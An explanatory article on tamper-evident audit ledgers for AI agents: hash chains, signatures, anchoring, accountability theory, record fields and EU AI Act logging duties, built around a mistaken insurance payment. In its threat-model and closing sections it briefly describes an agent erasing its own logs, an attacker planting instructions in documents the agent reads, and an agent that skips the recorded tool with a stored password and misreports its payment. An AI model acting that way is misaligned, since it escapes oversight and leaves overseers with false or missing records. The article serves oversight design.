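# Tamper-evident audit ledgers for AI decisions

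## What a decision ledger is and what accountability requires

A tamper-evident audit ledger is a record of what AI agents decided and did, designed so that someone outside the organisation can detect later changes to it. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts on other systems as well as producing text. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that delete files, send messages and issue payments. When one of these actions goes wrong, the people affected want to know what happened and who should answer for it. The organisation with the best record of events often also has the most to lose from it.

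Tamper-evident ledgers predate AI agents. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a precursor from 1991, an electronic ledger that chained signed documents together so that anyone could show that none of them had changed. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), agents now produce the kind of consequential, disputable actions that used to come only from people and cloud services. The paper adds that Article 12 of the EU AI Act calls for automatic event recording in high-risk AI systems but does not prescribe cryptographic protection for the record.

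### Entries, hashes and signatures

A log is a file or database table to which a program adds an entry whenever something of interest happens. A decision ledger is a log in which each entry describes one decision or action of an agent. A log is append-only if programs can add entries at the end but cannot change, reorder or remove existing ones. Mistakes therefore stay in an append-only log, and a program corrects one by adding an entry that refers back to it. A ledger may span several organisations, each of which writes its own series of numbered entries, called a segment.

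A database can enforce an append-only rule through permissions, but an administrator who controls the permissions can lift them, alter a row and restore them, and the table will show no sign of the change. Nian and colleagues rank append-only storage just one level above no protection on their four-level scale of log integrity. The next level links the entries by cryptographic hashes, and the highest adds digital signatures.

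A cryptographic hash function turns an input of nearly any length into a short output of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, for example, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Even a tiny change to the input gives an unrelated hash. The hash of the text "1" begins 6b86b273, while the hash of "2" begins d4735e3a. Some inputs must share a hash, because there are more possible inputs than outputs, but finding such a pair should take about 2^128 attempts. Yaga and colleagues calculate that the whole Bitcoin network, at its 2015 speed, would have needed roughly 36 trillion years to find one.

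This difficulty protects a log in two ways. Second-preimage resistance prevents someone from replacing an existing entry with a different text that has the same hash. Collision resistance prevents an easier attack, in which an organisation that writes its own entries prepares two texts with the same hash, files one, and produces the other if the entry is later questioned.

A hash stored next to its entry protects very little, because whoever rewrites the entry can also recompute the hash. Somebody else has to hold the hash, or a later hash that depends on it, which hash chains and Merkle trees make practical.

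A digital signature ties data to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes a signature from the data and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the data. A valid signature is good evidence that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this data. It doesn't identify that person, because an intruder who copies the key can produce the same valid signatures as its owner.

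### What "immutable" means in practice

People can change a tamper-evident record, unlike a tamper-proof one, but an auditor can detect the change. Ordinary storage cannot offer much stronger protection, because the owner of a disk can always wipe it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) gives a working definition of tamper-evident, which requires that later modification, deletion or gaps be detectable and that each entry carry an identity, a decision point and a time boundary.

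Many descriptions of ledgers nonetheless use the word "immutable". The NIST primer on blockchains initially did too. Blockchains are ledgers copied across many computers, with entries grouped into blocks that each contain a hash of the previous block. In their draft of January 2018, Yaga and colleagues called them "immutable digital ledger systems". In the final version that October, they called them "tamper evident and tamper resistant" and added a section on immutability, where they wrote that the usual description of blockchains as immutable is "not strictly true".

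They give practical reasons. A longer competing chain can replace the newest blocks. An attacker with more than half of the resources used to produce blocks can outpace everyone else, and the members of a consortium that runs its own chain can replace as many blocks as they like. In 2016, after an attacker drained $50 million from a program running on the Ethereum blockchain, holders of the currency voted, and most moved to a new version of the chain that returned the money. The old version kept running as Ethereum Classic, so anyone could compare the two.

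So "immutable" is best read as "detectable if changed, and perhaps hard to change". Detection also depends on a reference that the tamperer cannot alter. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system needs at least one of three assumptions to hold: that hashes published on a blockchain stay available and unaltered, that nobody has compromised the checkers' keys and equipment, or that a copy of the raw log exists on another machine. If all three fail, a rewritten log can look intact.

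A separate limit, which better cryptography does not remove, is that tamper evidence concerns only what happens to an entry after the recorder writes it. A sensor may malfunction and a person may type in something false, as Yaga and colleagues note, and there may be no way to tell from the ledger whether an input matched events.

Most agent systems keep no tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Nian and colleagues found such records in only two of the approaches they surveyed.

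### A wrong payment and three firms

Suppose that a driver claims for damage to a car. The insurer's agent assesses the claim and delegates the damage estimate to an agent run by a repair network. It then instructs a bank's agent to pay. The insurer writes segment A of the ledger, the repair network segment B and the bank segment C. The entries that matter, in the order of events, are these:

| Entry | Organisation | Content |
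|---|---|---|
| A1 | Insurer | Agent finds that the policy covers the damage |
| A2 | Insurer | Agent asks the repair network's agent for an estimate |
| B1 | Repair network | Agent sends an estimate of €2,400 |
| A3 | Insurer | Agent receives an estimate of €24,000 |
| A4 | Insurer | Agent instructs the bank's agent to pay €24,000 |
| C1 | Bank | Agent pays €24,000 |

The repair costs €2,400. The insurer points to A3 and blames the repair network for a wild estimate. The repair network points to B1 and blames the insurer for garbling the figure. The insurer also says the bank should have held such a large payment until a human approved it, and the bank replies that it carried out a valid instruction.

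If all three segments are tamper-evident and an auditor finds them unchanged, then neither the insurer nor the repair network rewrote its figure after the dispute began. The auditor still cannot tell which figure passed between them, because B1 and A3 can both be unchanged even if one of them is false. If the repair network's agent had signed its reply and the insurer had kept the signed message, the auditor could quickly settle the question.

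Disputes like this are a common concern in the field. In one scenario that Bindschaedler and colleagues designed for, one organisation's agent delegates a task to another's, and the two organisations later disagree over whether anyone authorised a harmful action. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records the last agent's call to an outside service but not the earlier agent that started the task, so an investigator cannot trace the call back to whoever requested it.

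Four roles recur in these cases. The operator runs the agent and usually keeps its log. In the example, each firm is an operator. The recorder is the software that writes the entries, often by intercepting each call the agent makes to a tool. The auditor checks the log without having to trust the operator. The forum is the body an actor must answer to, such as a court, a regulator or a client. One body can be both auditor and forum, but the jobs differ. An auditor can establish that segment B is intact, while a forum decides whether the repair network owes anyone money. The usual monitoring tools for agents have no place for an auditor because their design assumes, as Bindschaedler and colleagues put it, "a single party that both produces and consumes telemetry".

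### Who might alter the log

An intruder on the host, the machine where the agent and recorder run, has a reason to alter the log to hide their actions. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that an intruder who gains control of the host can then edit, delete, or reorder entries, or show different histories to different readers. Like Schneier and Kelsey in 1999, they hold that the log can protect entries written before the break-in, but that nobody should trust later entries because the intruder controls what the recorder writes.

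An operator with something to hide can alter its records without breaking in, because it owns the machine, holds the signing keys and administers the storage. Conventional security controls are poorly suited to this case. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* summarises NIST's controls as protecting audit information against unauthorised modification and deletion, but the operator decides what is authorised. Amazon's CloudTrail service lets customers check the integrity of their cloud logs, but the check depends on trusting Amazon. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that such trust fails once the operator is a party to the dispute, as every operator is in the insurance case.

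The agent may also be able to write to its own record. Many agents can run commands and edit files, including the log if it is on the same machine under the same permissions. An agent told to free up disk space might delete old logs without any malicious intent. An attacker can also work through the agent, for instance by planting instructions in a document it reads. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that someone who compromises an agent could erase the evidence of the compromise, and reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logging that resists tampering by the agent systems themselves.

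A defence that works against one tamperer may not work against another. Running the recorder under an account that the agent cannot use should keep the agent out, but it does nothing against an operator who owns both accounts. Promptly sending hashes to an outside party helps against all three tamperers, but only for entries written before the tampering started.

All three can also avoid having to alter entries by making sure the recorder never writes them. The system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built explicitly does not aim for completeness, which means that the log contains every action it should.

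### What it takes to hold someone to account

People who propose these ledgers usually promise accountability. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, writes in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the word has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Writing about the European Union, he traces the word to bookkeeping and to the Domesday survey, for which William I made English property holders render a count of what they owned. He defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

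Under this definition, publishing information is not enough for accountability, because transparency does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise it. A ledger that anyone may read but nobody has the job of reading provides only transparency. Explaining oneself is not enough either. For Bovens, the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still secure redress.

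Bovens had officials and public bodies in mind. An AI agent cannot pay a fine or lose a career, so the actor in his sense has to be the operator or someone who works for it. The agent's behaviour is part of the conduct that the operator must explain.

Bovens's account also has a name for the insurance case, the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. One remedy he describes is to hold the whole organisation to account and leave it to sort out its own people. This complicates the central claim of Nian and colleagues that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. They define accountability as the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility, which makes the claim close to true by definition. In Bovens's sense, a court could make the insurer answer for a bad payment without opening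 segment A. This remedy works less well among the insurer, the repair network and the bank, and a shared record looks most useful there, because someone must first decide which organisation to hold to account.

Bovens's definition implies four steps that a record may help with. Somebody must detect the act before a forum can demand an explanation. The forum must be able to reconstruct what happened to question that explanation, and it must attribute the act to someone to pass judgement. Consequences then require a sanction. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a similar sequence from the political scientist Johan Olsen, who adds setting and applying standards for judging conduct. A ledger cannot supply those standards, but it can preserve the rule that was in force when the act took place.

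Detecting an act is different from detecting tampering. In the insurance case, every segment could pass every integrity check even though the €24,000 payment was wrong. Someone comparing B1 with A3 that afternoon would have caught the mismatch, but if nobody is assigned to compare them, it goes unnoticed until the repair bill arrives.

Reconstruction is the most natural use of the ledger, since the six entries put the events in order and show where the figure changed. For attribution, the auditor also needs the link from A2 to B1, to show that the estimate answered this request and no other, and some proof of what the repair network actually sent.

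Researchers disagree about whether ledgers do more than help prove afterwards what happened. But sanctioning depends largely on things outside the ledger, such as a contract that allocates the loss or a regulator with the power to fine. If the insurer's contract with the repair network excludes liability for estimates, the insurer may gain very little by proving that the €24,000 came from the network.

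## Four views of what an append-only record achieves

Writers on these ledgers hold roughly four views. The verification view is that accountability requires a record that outsiders can check without trusting the operator. The simple-protection view is that access controls, write-once storage or an internal hash chain are enough for most purposes. The forum view is that a record changes little unless somebody with the power to act reads it. The minimisation view is that permanent records of decisions about people do harm, so organisations should keep as few as possible. Some writers hold parts of more than one view.

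### The verification view

This view starts from the operator's conflict of interest once its agent has caused harm. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) describe a system for working out which agents caused an accident. They argue that today's agent logs were built for debugging, so they do not establish who wrote an entry, what order the entries came in or whether any are missing, and are open to dispute as soon as liability is at stake.

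In this design, each agent signs every message it sends and lists the hashes of the messages it is acting on. Citing a message counts as an admission that the agent acted because of it. In the insurance case, the insurer's instruction to pay €24,000 would have to cite the repair network's signed estimate of €2,400, and anyone holding both messages could see that the figure changed on the insurer's side.

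Several people have taken a similar position in drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises many of the internet's protocols. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no official standing unless the IETF takes it up. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Three agents handled the request, one each for the traveller, the booking agency and the airline, and the traveller cannot tell which is to blame. Under the draft's design, each participant records its own behaviour, and online services record requests as they received them, not as the agent reported them. A separate auditing service then signs the records, because an agent's record of itself would not convince a third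 party.

Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, sums up the position as "Verify, Don't Trust". With ordinary logs, he argues, an auditor cannot distinguish a quiet week from one whose entries were deleted. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, also wants records that outsiders can verify independently, with the operator issuing the signed statements. Hood (2026), in *AGTP-LOG*, gives the signing key to the platform that governs the agents, so that an agent cannot forge its own trail. This does not protect the record from whoever runs the platform.

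Anchoring a log means publishing a hash of it where the operator cannot withdraw the hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare what outsiders have to trust under different ways of anchoring. A transparency log is an append-only log, usually public, that issues proofs of what it contains. A timestamping authority signs a hash together with the time it received it.

| Where the hash goes | What outsiders must trust | What the parties must agree on beforehand |
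|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | The operator | Not applicable, since only the operator can verify |
| A signed digest | The signing key | Whose keys count |
| A transparency log | The log's operator | Which log to use |
| A timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority to use |
| A public blockchain | That the chain keeps running | Nothing |

The last row matters when agents from firms with no previous relationship do business and later have a dispute. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-fee chain. They think a hash chain on write-once storage suffices for internal audit, and that two firms that have already agreed on an auditor may do better with a transparency log or a timestamping authority.

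The legal argument for this view is weaker than some of its supporters suggest. Kamimura lists tamper-evident storage among the requirements of Article 12 of the EU AI Act, but the article requires only automatic event recording. Kamimura and Sharif (*Agent Audit Trail*, another IETF draft, 2026) both give August 2026 as the date the duty takes effect. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

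According to the verification view, accountability needs tamper-evident records. The strongest evidence against this view would be a long run of serious disputes that courts or regulators settled soundly using operators' ordinary logs, where nobody later found that an operator had altered the logs.

### The simple-protection view

Microsoft (2026) released its Agent Governance Toolkit, a free set of controls for AI agents, in April 2026. Its engineers explain their choice of log in *ADR-0017*, a short design record. They wanted to detect any change to past entries, prove that an entry existed at a given position and let someone verify the log offline, while adding less than a millisecond per entry. They rejected a blockchain because it was complex to operate and too slow. They chose an internal hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, and they publish nothing externally.

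Microsoft's toolkit also pairs the log with other defences: sandboxes that limit which tools an agent can use, approval steps for risky actions and an automatic kill switch. A firm that prevents most harmful actions has fewer disputes to settle, so it may reasonably prefer to focus on prevention.

Complexity is the better of the two reasons for rejecting a blockchain. A firm that anchors its log has to manage another set of keys, pay fees and notice when publication fails. Speed is a weaker objection because a recorder does not have to publish each entry before the agent acts. It can collect a hundred entries and publish one hash for all of them while the agent carries on, as Bindschaedler and colleagues' system is meant to do in production. Microsoft could also have got an outside reference from a timestamping authority, without a blockchain.

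*ADR-0017* acknowledges that the hash chain offers no protection if someone replaces all of it. To change entry A3, for example, the insurer could edit it, recompute its hash and that of every later entry, and hand over the new chain. An auditor who checks the new chain offline will find that every hash matches. Microsoft's *Tutorial 04 — Audit Logging & Compliance* nevertheless tells users they need a "tamper-proof log", which is more than the hash chain provides.

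Ordinary practice is often less strict than what Microsoft asks for. According to Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, the documentation for a framework that connects agents, the software emits a record of each security-relevant event but keeps no audit database of its own. The operator sends the records to its existing logging service and decides there how long to keep them and whether anyone can change them.

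The best precedent for this view comes from American financial regulation. For years the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required brokers who kept electronic records to use write-once storage and to engage a third party who could access and download the records and who undertook to help regulators obtain them. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), the commission relaxed both rules in October 2022. A broker may now use a system that permits changes if it keeps a time-stamped trail of every modification and deletion and can recreate the original. One of the broker's own executives may give the undertaking in place of the third party. Kamimura cites this SEC rule as a source of demand for independently verifiable records, although the amendments loosened it.

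The precedent is limited because brokers answer to a regulator that can demand their records, examine their firms and punish them for falsifying records. Many operators of AI agents have no such supervisor, so their executives' promises are less reliable because breaking them is less likely to end a career.

An internal hash chain would be shown to be insufficient for disputes if there were one well-documented case where an operator replaced its whole chain and nobody noticed until a copy turned up elsewhere. Several such cases would make it hard to argue that an internal chain is enough for most uses, since few operators know in advance which records someone will dispute.

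### The forum view

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency as a way of holding algorithms to account. They discuss disclosure in general, but several of the limits also apply to ledgers. Exposing people's conduct has little effect if they are powerful enough to ignore the exposure. An organisation can hide important information by disclosing too much, and the record of an agent that makes thousands of tool calls may hide it without anyone intending to. People can also look inside a system without understanding it. Ananny and Crawford recommend studying the people, institutions and software together, since the reasons for a bad outcome often lie outside the program.

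On this view, the six entries in the insurance case are useful only if the insurer's regulator or a court takes an interest, can understand them and can order a remedy, and better cryptography affects none of these conditions.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing a program's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that its decisions are fair. Experts often cannot tell from code how a program will behave, and publication can expose private data or help people game the system. In one of the paper's examples, the American visa lottery, the government could commit in advance to the program that picks the winners by publishing a value that fixes the program without revealing it. The government could then prove to each entrant that the announced result came from that program.

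They support the forum view only in part, because their remedy is cryptographic and resembles what the verification view proposes. But they agree with the forum view that proving an agency applied its announced rule to everyone doesn't show whether the rule was a good one, and they leave that question to legal and political oversight.

Du and Chen support verification but prove a related limit on it. If agents can make honest mistakes, no test based on the record alone can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every wrong output that caused harm. They therefore offer their system's findings as an input to human and legal judgement. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that although anchoring lets anyone verify a log, it gives nobody a reason to do so. They suggest that recorders put down a deposit that a third party could claim by proving fraud.

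Defenders of transparency reply that its critics have shown only that it is insufficient. Margot Kaminski, in *Understanding Transparency in Algorithmic Accountability* (2020), argues that it remains necessary, and that critics wrongly picture it as a dump of code or an explanation given to one individual. Disclosure can also go to regulators and outside experts. Paul de Laat, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (2018), concludes that full transparency is currently feasible only towards oversight bodies, and generally advises against extending it to the public. Both replies are compatible with the claim that a forum must exist, and they suggest that a ledger's designer should decide who will read it before deciding how to protect it.

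The forum view would be weakened most if recording alone changed conduct. For example, operators might become measurably more careful once their agents' actions went into a ledger they could not rewrite undetected, even though no outsider routinely read it and no regulator had acted on such a ledger. The record would then be producing much of the effect that this view attributes to the forum.

### The minimisation view

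Most people described in a decision ledger did not ask to be recorded. In the insurance case, the driver wanted a car repaired, and three firms now hold permanent records about the driver, including any mistakes the firms made.

By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. It also gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. The French data-protection authority, CNIL, applied these principles to blockchains in 2018 guidance. It advised organisations to ask first whether they needed a blockchain, and to avoid putting readable personal data on one. In draft guidelines published in April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, advised that organisations should generally not store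 personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data-protection principles.

The scholarly case for forgetting is older than blockchains. Jean-François Blanchette and Deborah Johnson, in *Data Retention and the Panoptic Society* (2002), point out that societies have deliberately built forgetting into some institutions. Bankruptcy law lets debtors start again, and legislators have limited how long juvenile offences and old debts can count against a person. Cheap storage erodes these arrangements, though nobody decided to abolish them. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, in *Delete* (2009), argues that people need to be able to outgrow their past, and proposes giving digital information an expiry date.

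Designers of agent ledgers accept much of this. Sharif's draft keeps raw personal data out of the entries and stores hashes instead, and Kamimura calls the conflict between append-only logs and deletion rights a "fundamental tension". Keeping the content elsewhere, where someone can delete it, removes only part of the problem. Kühlewind and Birkholz explain that even an entry that holds only a hash reveals that an interaction took place and when, and that the identifiers linking entries across firms can reveal who took part and how the work was divided. They note that people already use similar tracing data to profile accounts and scout targets for attack.

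Minimisation lets an operator with something to hide delete evidence and cite data protection as the reason. The GDPR partly guards against this by requiring organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance and by exempting data needed for legal claims from the right to erasure. But the exemption helps a claimant only if the data still exist when the claim arises. The strongest evidence against minimisation would therefore be cases in which people wronged by an automated decision lost their claims because the operator had already deleted the record, lawfully and on schedule.

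### Where the views part

The verification view and the simple-protection view disagree about whether the operator is an adversary, and both can be right about different cases. The insurer's own auditors may have good reason to trust its log, but the repair network has none once it is accused. An operator must choose its protection before it knows which case it will face, because a hash published today cannot show whether somebody rewrote last month's entries last week. Whether the extra protection is worthwhile depends on how often operators alter their records.

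The verification camp disagrees about whether auditors can prove a log complete. Kamimura claims they can. He relies on inclusion proofs, which show that an entry is in the log; consistency proofs, which show that a later log extends an earlier one; and sequence numbers, which expose gaps. With these, an auditor can detect that an operator removed an entry after writing it and committing to the log. But if the recorder never wrote the entry, the auditor cannot detect the omission, because an action that never received a number leaves no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore do not claim completeness. Du and Chen assume that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel, and acknowledge that an auditor working from the record cannot see anything outside that channel.

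Comparing records from both sides of an exchange can reveal omissions. If the insurer had never logged the estimate it received, the repair network's entry B1 would still show that the network sent one. Kühlewind and Birkholz rely on this corroboration but admit it fails when a service refuses to record what happened or when all the operators collude.

All the proposals still require some trust, and they differ mainly in where they place it. Even a blockchain holds only a hash, so an outsider must still get the entry and its proof from the operator or from a store the parties arranged beforehand. The operator can no longer pass off a rewritten entry as the original, but it can decline to produce anything. The SEC deals with that risk by requiring a named person to promise access. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering important records with several transparency services and checking that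 the services agree.

Who reads the record depends partly on who has the right to read it and who has a reason to. In the insurance case, the repair network has good reason to inspect the insurer's segment but probably no right to. The insurer's regulator may have the right but is unlikely to look into a single payment of €24,000. Giving the repair network access to the few entries about its own estimate might do more for accountability than publishing hashes of every entry. Testing this would require evidence of who opened the records and what they were then able to change.

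The harm a permanent record can do depends on whom its entries identify and for how long. Bindschaedler and colleagues want each human approval to carry a signature linking the approver to the action, since a forum may need to question that person. Sharif's draft recommends recording a pseudonym or a job role when a human overrides an agent, to protect the same kind of employee. There is a similar conflict over how long to keep entries. Kamimura gives the AI Act's minimum as six months, which may be too short for a driver who discovers a year later that an agent wrongly refused a claim, but a record with no end date could last far too long for an employee who approved one bad payment.

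## What the record of an agent's decision must contain and guarantee

Alteration is only one way a record can fail. An entry may never have been written, its author may deny writing it, or the operator may have deleted it by the time someone complains about the decision. A ledger therefore needs several guarantees, and a mechanism that provides one may not provide the others.

A signed head is a signed hash that commits its signer to the whole content of a log at a stated length. A fork is a pair of conflicting versions of one log, each shown to different readers. A witness is an independent party that checks and countersigns signed heads. A replica is a copy of one or more log segments held at another site.

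| Guarantee | What it promises | Who could break it | What kind of mechanism protects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody can change a past entry undetected | An intruder, the operator, or an agent that can write to its own log | Hashes that link the entries, with a signed head kept elsewhere |
| Order | The entries stand in the sequence in which the recorder wrote them | Anyone who can rewrite the log or set the machine's clock | Linked hashes, counters, timestamps from outside |
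| Authorship | The named party produced the entry | A thief who copies a key, or an author who later denies the entry | Digital signatures and careful custody of keys |
| Completeness | The log holds every action that it should | An operator who switches the recorder off, an agent that finds another route, a programmer who forgets one | Gateways, receipts from the other side, attested hardware |
| Agreement between readers | Every reader sees the same log | An operator that keeps a fork | Witnesses, anchoring, readers who compare signed heads |
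| Availability | An auditor can obtain the entries when they matter | An operator that refuses, goes bankrupt or loses a disk | Replicas and a duty to disclose |
| Confidentiality | Only authorised people can read the contents | A curious employee, an intruder, an auditor who receives too much | Encryption, access controls, disclosure of single entries |
| Retention | Entries last as long as they should and no longer | An operator that deletes early or never deletes | Storage locks, deletion schedules, destruction of keys |

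Cryptography is good at protecting integrity, order, authorship and agreement between readers, as long as someone other than the operator keeps a signed head. It helps less with availability and retention, which depend on people with a duty to keep the data and hand it over. Completeness is the hardest to guarantee, because an unrecorded event may leave nothing to check.

Some of the guarantees conflict. If the insurer encrypts its segment and holds the only key, the segment is confidential, but an auditor can read it only when the insurer cooperates.

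When an agent calls several tools at once, the log shows the order in which the recorder received the results, which may differ from the order of cause and effect. Bindschaedler and colleagues let the recorder tag simultaneous calls as a group, so that an auditor does not mistake one for the cause of another.

### Eight fields for one payment

An entry that contains only "payment made" is of little use, even if it is perfectly protected. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, the Agent Flight Recorder, gives each entry eight fields that record an action from the model's proposal to the action's result. To fill them in for the wrong payment, suppose the insurer lets its agent pay claims of up to €25,000 without asking anyone, and the bank screens payments for fraud but sets no limit for this client.

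| Field | What it holds | Insurer's entry A4 | Bank's entry C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | Instruct the bank to pay €24,000 on this claim | Transfer €24,000 |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that applied, their version and their verdicts | Payment limit, version 7: allow | Fraud screen, version 31: allow |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and what prompt they saw | None needed | None needed |
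| Execution | The exact command that ran | The request as sent to the bank's agent | The order as sent to the payment system |
| Effects | What came back or changed | The bank's confirmation | The insurer's balance falls by €24,000 |
| Context provenance | The sources and earlier outputs used, with hashes, and the environment | Hash of the estimate in A3; live system | Hash of the insurer's instruction; live system |
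| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent, its tools and its packages | Claims agent and message reader | Payment agent and transfer tool |
| Delegation provenance | Who asked, the hash of their entry, and the authority they gave | None, since the insurer's own agent began the payment | Insurer's agent, hash of A4, claims up to €25,000 |

The record needs both intent and execution because software between the model and the tool can change a request. Here both fields give €24,000. If the model had proposed €2,400 and the request had gone out for €24,000, comparing the two fields would show that the error came from the insurer's payment code rather than the model.

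Code provenance could explain the mismatch between B1 and A3. Suppose the repair network sent the figure as 2400.0 and the insurer's message reader dropped the decimal point. An investigator with the original message and the hash of the message reader can find that exact version, run the message through it and see that it outputs 24000. With only a version number, the investigator would have to trust that the insurer had not quietly rebuilt the program under the same number.

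The records of policy evaluation and human approval are relevant to the insurer's complaint that the bank should have held the payment. They show that the insurer's own limit let the payment through and that the bank's rules required no approval. The version number matters because a different rule can produce a different verdict on the same facts. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty in one test, keeping the causes of each incident fixed, the finding on who was culpable flipped in 69.8% of cases.

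The approval prompt is an easily overlooked part of the record. An employee who clicked "approve" on a message that gave the claim number but not the amount approved something different from an employee who saw the €24,000.

Separate fields also make a long log searchable. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched the text of an ordinary log for rule checks and got 79 lines, only one of them relevant.

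Each of these fields needs one exact written form. The amounts 24000, 24000.0 and 2.4e4 are equal, but their hashes differ, so a program that checks an entry will report an unchanged amount as altered if it writes numbers differently from the program that recorded it. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with a binary format that has fixed rules for numbers and field order.

Because the eight-field entry includes the effects, the recorder can finish it only after the tool has replied. If the machine crashes after the bank has paid but before the recorder has written A4, the insurer's log will have no record of the payment.

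### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Sharif's Agent Audit Trail handles that crash better because it records a tool call and its response separately, so a call with no response stays visible. The Agent Audit Trail is an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted, and the March 2026 version was due to expire on 29 September 2026.

The draft requires eleven fields in every record and makes signatures optional. Five fields identify the record, its time, the agent, the agent's version and the session. Four give the type of action, its details, its outcome and a "trust level" for how well the agent has proved its identity. The other two link the record to the one before it. The seven types of action are tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegations, escalations to a human or a more senior system, errors, and lifecycle events such as starting and stopping.

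The draft replaces raw inputs and outputs with hashes, so A3 would hold a hash of the estimate that the insurer received, and B1 would hold a hash of the estimate that the repair network sent. If both firms hashed the same part of the message, an auditor could see that the two versions differed without learning either amount. To learn what each amount was, the auditor would need the original messages. The draft allows the operator to keep raw data in a separate system but does not require this.

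A hasty reader would misread the outcome field. It takes one of five values, and "success" means only that the action completed as intended. The €24,000 payment would probably count as a success, because the agent intended to pay that amount and did.

The draft has other gaps compared with the Flight Recorder. It has a field for a human who intervenes in or overrides an action, and a record type for escalation, but no dedicated field for the ordinary approval that lets an action proceed. A reference to the rule that governed a decision is optional. The draft records the sources the agent consulted only as a hash of the agent's input. For the dispute between the three firms, the Flight Recorder's fields would be more useful, mainly because they connect the payment to the estimate and to the code that read it. A firm worried about holding too much personal data might still prefer the draft.

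### What European law requires

The EU AI Act is less specific than either format. Article 12, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor it in use. The article does not mention hashes, signatures or any protection against later changes.

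The EU AI Act's only detailed list of what logs must contain covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

Articles 19 and 26 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. Providers are the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers are the organisations that use it. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Neither article prescribes cryptography, so a deployer could comply with an ordinary database and a backup.

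Some technical drafts misplace or overstate these duties. Sharif attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 and says the article also requires logging to follow recognised standards, which it does not. He recommends keeping high-risk systems' records for twelve months to leave time for audits and investigations.

The duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved both of the original start dates back:

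- 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.
- 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The rules apply to systems already on the market when their compliance date arrives only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The drafts that still cite August 2026 therefore overstate the urgency.

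These duties probably would not apply to the insurer's agent. The Annex III entry on insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not claims for damaged cars. Many agents that move money or delete files won't be covered either, so only contracts, other laws or fear of disputes will give their operators reason to keep good records.

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, may specify the format in more detail. In July 2026 Kamimura listed it as a Draft International Standard still in development. At that stage national standards bodies comment and vote on the text, which can change. The Omnibus cites the delay in preparing standards for high-risk systems as one of the reasons for postponing the duties.

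### An intact record can be incomplete or false

Suppose the insurer's recorder covers only the official payment tool, but the agent can also run commands on its machine, where a file holds the password for the bank. One day the payment tool is slow, so the agent writes a short script, logs in with the password and pays the claim. The payment is missing from segment A, which runs from A3 straight to the next claim. The segment's numbers are still consecutive and every hash matches, so an auditor who checks it will correctly report that nobody has altered it.

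The ledger preserves false entries as well as true ones. If the message reader turned €2,400 into €24,000, A3 accurately records the wrong figure. An agent may also write in its closing note that it paid the sum the repair network quoted, even if it did not, and the ledger will preserve that note. The Flight Recorder reduces this last problem by recording what the tool returned instead of the agent's account of it. The return value can also be wrong, for instance when a payment system confirms a transfer that later bounces.

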